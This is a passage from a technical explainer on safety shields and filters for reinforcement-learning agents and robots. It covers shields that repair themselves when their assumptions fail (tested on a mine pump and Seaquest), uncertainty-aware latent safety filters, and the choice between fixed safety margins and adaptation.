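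Their main example is a pump in a mine. One guarantee requires the pump to run when the water is high, and another requires it to stay off when there is methane, which could explode. These guarantees are compatible only if high water and methane never occur together, as the designer assumed. If they do, every choice breaks a guarantee, so the original shield has no valid action.

The method checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, it pauses the agent and repairs the specification:

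1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened. Here it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
2. It checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees.
3. If not, it finds a way in which the environment could force a violation, and weakens the guarantees until that no longer counts as one. Here the pump must run at high water only if there is no methane.
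4. It derives a new shield from the repaired rules.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the assumption held, then tested them where it didn't. The rewards are penalties for electricity, pump switching and high water, so values closer to zero are better. The figures are averages over ten training runs. The last row shows a fixed controller without a learned agent.

| Protection in the test | Runs that followed the repaired rules | Average reward | Steps overridden |
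|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −672 | None |
| Original shield, which let the agent act when the rules conflicted | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Shield that repaired itself | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 | Not applicable |

The agent earned only slightly less reward with the repaired shield than with the original. However, the test measured success by the repaired rules, which the new shield enforces by design. Choosing which rule to relax is harder. A computer can find a consistent set of rules, but someone must first decide which danger is worse. Here the researchers had assumed that risking an explosion by pumping while methane was present was worse than risking a flood, so the method relaxed the rule about high water.

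A second test used the submarine game Seaquest, modified so that oxygen ran out faster than the shield was designed for. Once the supply fell to 48 units, the submarine used two units per step instead of one. The original shield failed in every test run, while the repaired one never let the oxygen run out. The average reward still fell from 225 in training to 59 in the test. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the agents may have memorised a route and may need retraining.

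The shield could be repaired because the change came while the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface from any depth. The submarine rises four units of depth per step, so surfacing from the deepest point, 92, takes 23 steps and uses 46 units of oxygen at the faster rate. The researchers made the change with 48 units left so that the shield could keep all its guarantees. If the change had come with 30 units left, the original shield could already have let the submarine go too deep to return.

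The car has the same problem. Pausing is harmless for a pump controller that can switch off, but a car at 6 m/s keeps moving. If its brakes are weak and the obstacle is 12 m away, the only rule the filter has left to weaken is the one against hitting it.

The method also can't promptly detect when certain assumptions fail. The water level will always come down eventually only if the methane clears for at least two steps from time to time. No finite wait can prove that the methane will never clear for that long, so the monitor can only warn engineers when the wait becomes suspiciously long.

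### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

A filter can also try to avoid situations that its model doesn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes such a filter for robots that see through cameras. The filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change after an action. A safety critic and a fallback policy then learn from the world model's predictions.

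Such a model can make absurd predictions about situations missing from its data. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid a rectangular area that it never entered in training. When the model predicts what happens if the car drives into that area, the car jumps to a safe place in the next predicted image. A filter that relies on this prediction would allow the car to enter the area.

Seo and colleagues therefore make the filter avoid situations in which several prediction networks disagree, as Dyna-SAuR does. They measure the disagreement as

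u = H(combined prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks agree about it. If each is confident about a different outcome, u is high. The researchers choose a threshold ε from held-out runs so that most familiar transitions fall below it.

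They then add the uncertain situations to the failure set. If ℓ is the ordinary safety margin, the new margin is

min{ ℓ, κ · (ε − u) },

where κ is a positive scaling factor. It becomes negative if the robot is about to fail or if the model no longer knows what will happen. The critic and fallback policy learn from this combined margin, so the filter turns the robot back before it reaches an unfamiliar situation.

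Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and with a real robot arm, including a game of Jenga in which a person controlled the arm. They report that it prevented failures even though the world model's training data covered only some of the possible hazards. The filter's threshold, like the one in Prashant and colleagues' detector, can guarantee a limit on false alarms but not on missed dangers.

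This filter also relies on dangerous situations looking different from the training data. It measures how much the networks' predictions disagree before the robot acts, and doesn't compare them with what happens afterwards. If a wet road looks like a dry one, all the networks may predict normal braking, and u stays low. The filter protects against gaps in the training data, but the robot still needs a wrapper to catch a hidden change in the dynamics.

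### Margins in advance or adaptation afterwards

A designer who fears that the brakes might lose half their force can design the filter as if they already had. If the car can see 20 m ahead, a filter designed for braking at 2 m/s² allows about 8.9 m/s, and one designed for 1 m/s² allows 6.3 m/s. The car with the second filter is 29% slower on every trip, even if its brakes never weaken. Stolz and colleagues point out that such margins have to stay small to avoid excessive caution, so they can't cover large changes.

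An adaptive filter lets the car drive at 8.9 m/s until something changes, but the car is then at risk until the filter adapts. This period includes the wait until the car next brakes hard and the detector's delay.

The reward lost to caution varies by task, and in Seaquest any loss was too small to detect. A shield designed for the faster oxygen loss from the start averaged a reward of 262 in training and 76 in the test, while the adaptive shield averaged 225 and 59. With only five training runs for each shield, those differences could be due to chance. Engineers should measure the loss for their own task before they accept the risk of adapting late.

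The filter needs a margin in advance for sudden changes that stay hidden until an emergency, because no alarm can come early enough. Adaptation suits gradual wear and can also recover some of the performance lost to the margin. For example, the car could drive at 6.3 m/s by default and go faster only for a limited time after a hard braking test on a clear road. The safe length of that period depends on how quickly the brakes could fail after passing the test. The car can't measure this in advance, so the designer has to make an assumption about it.
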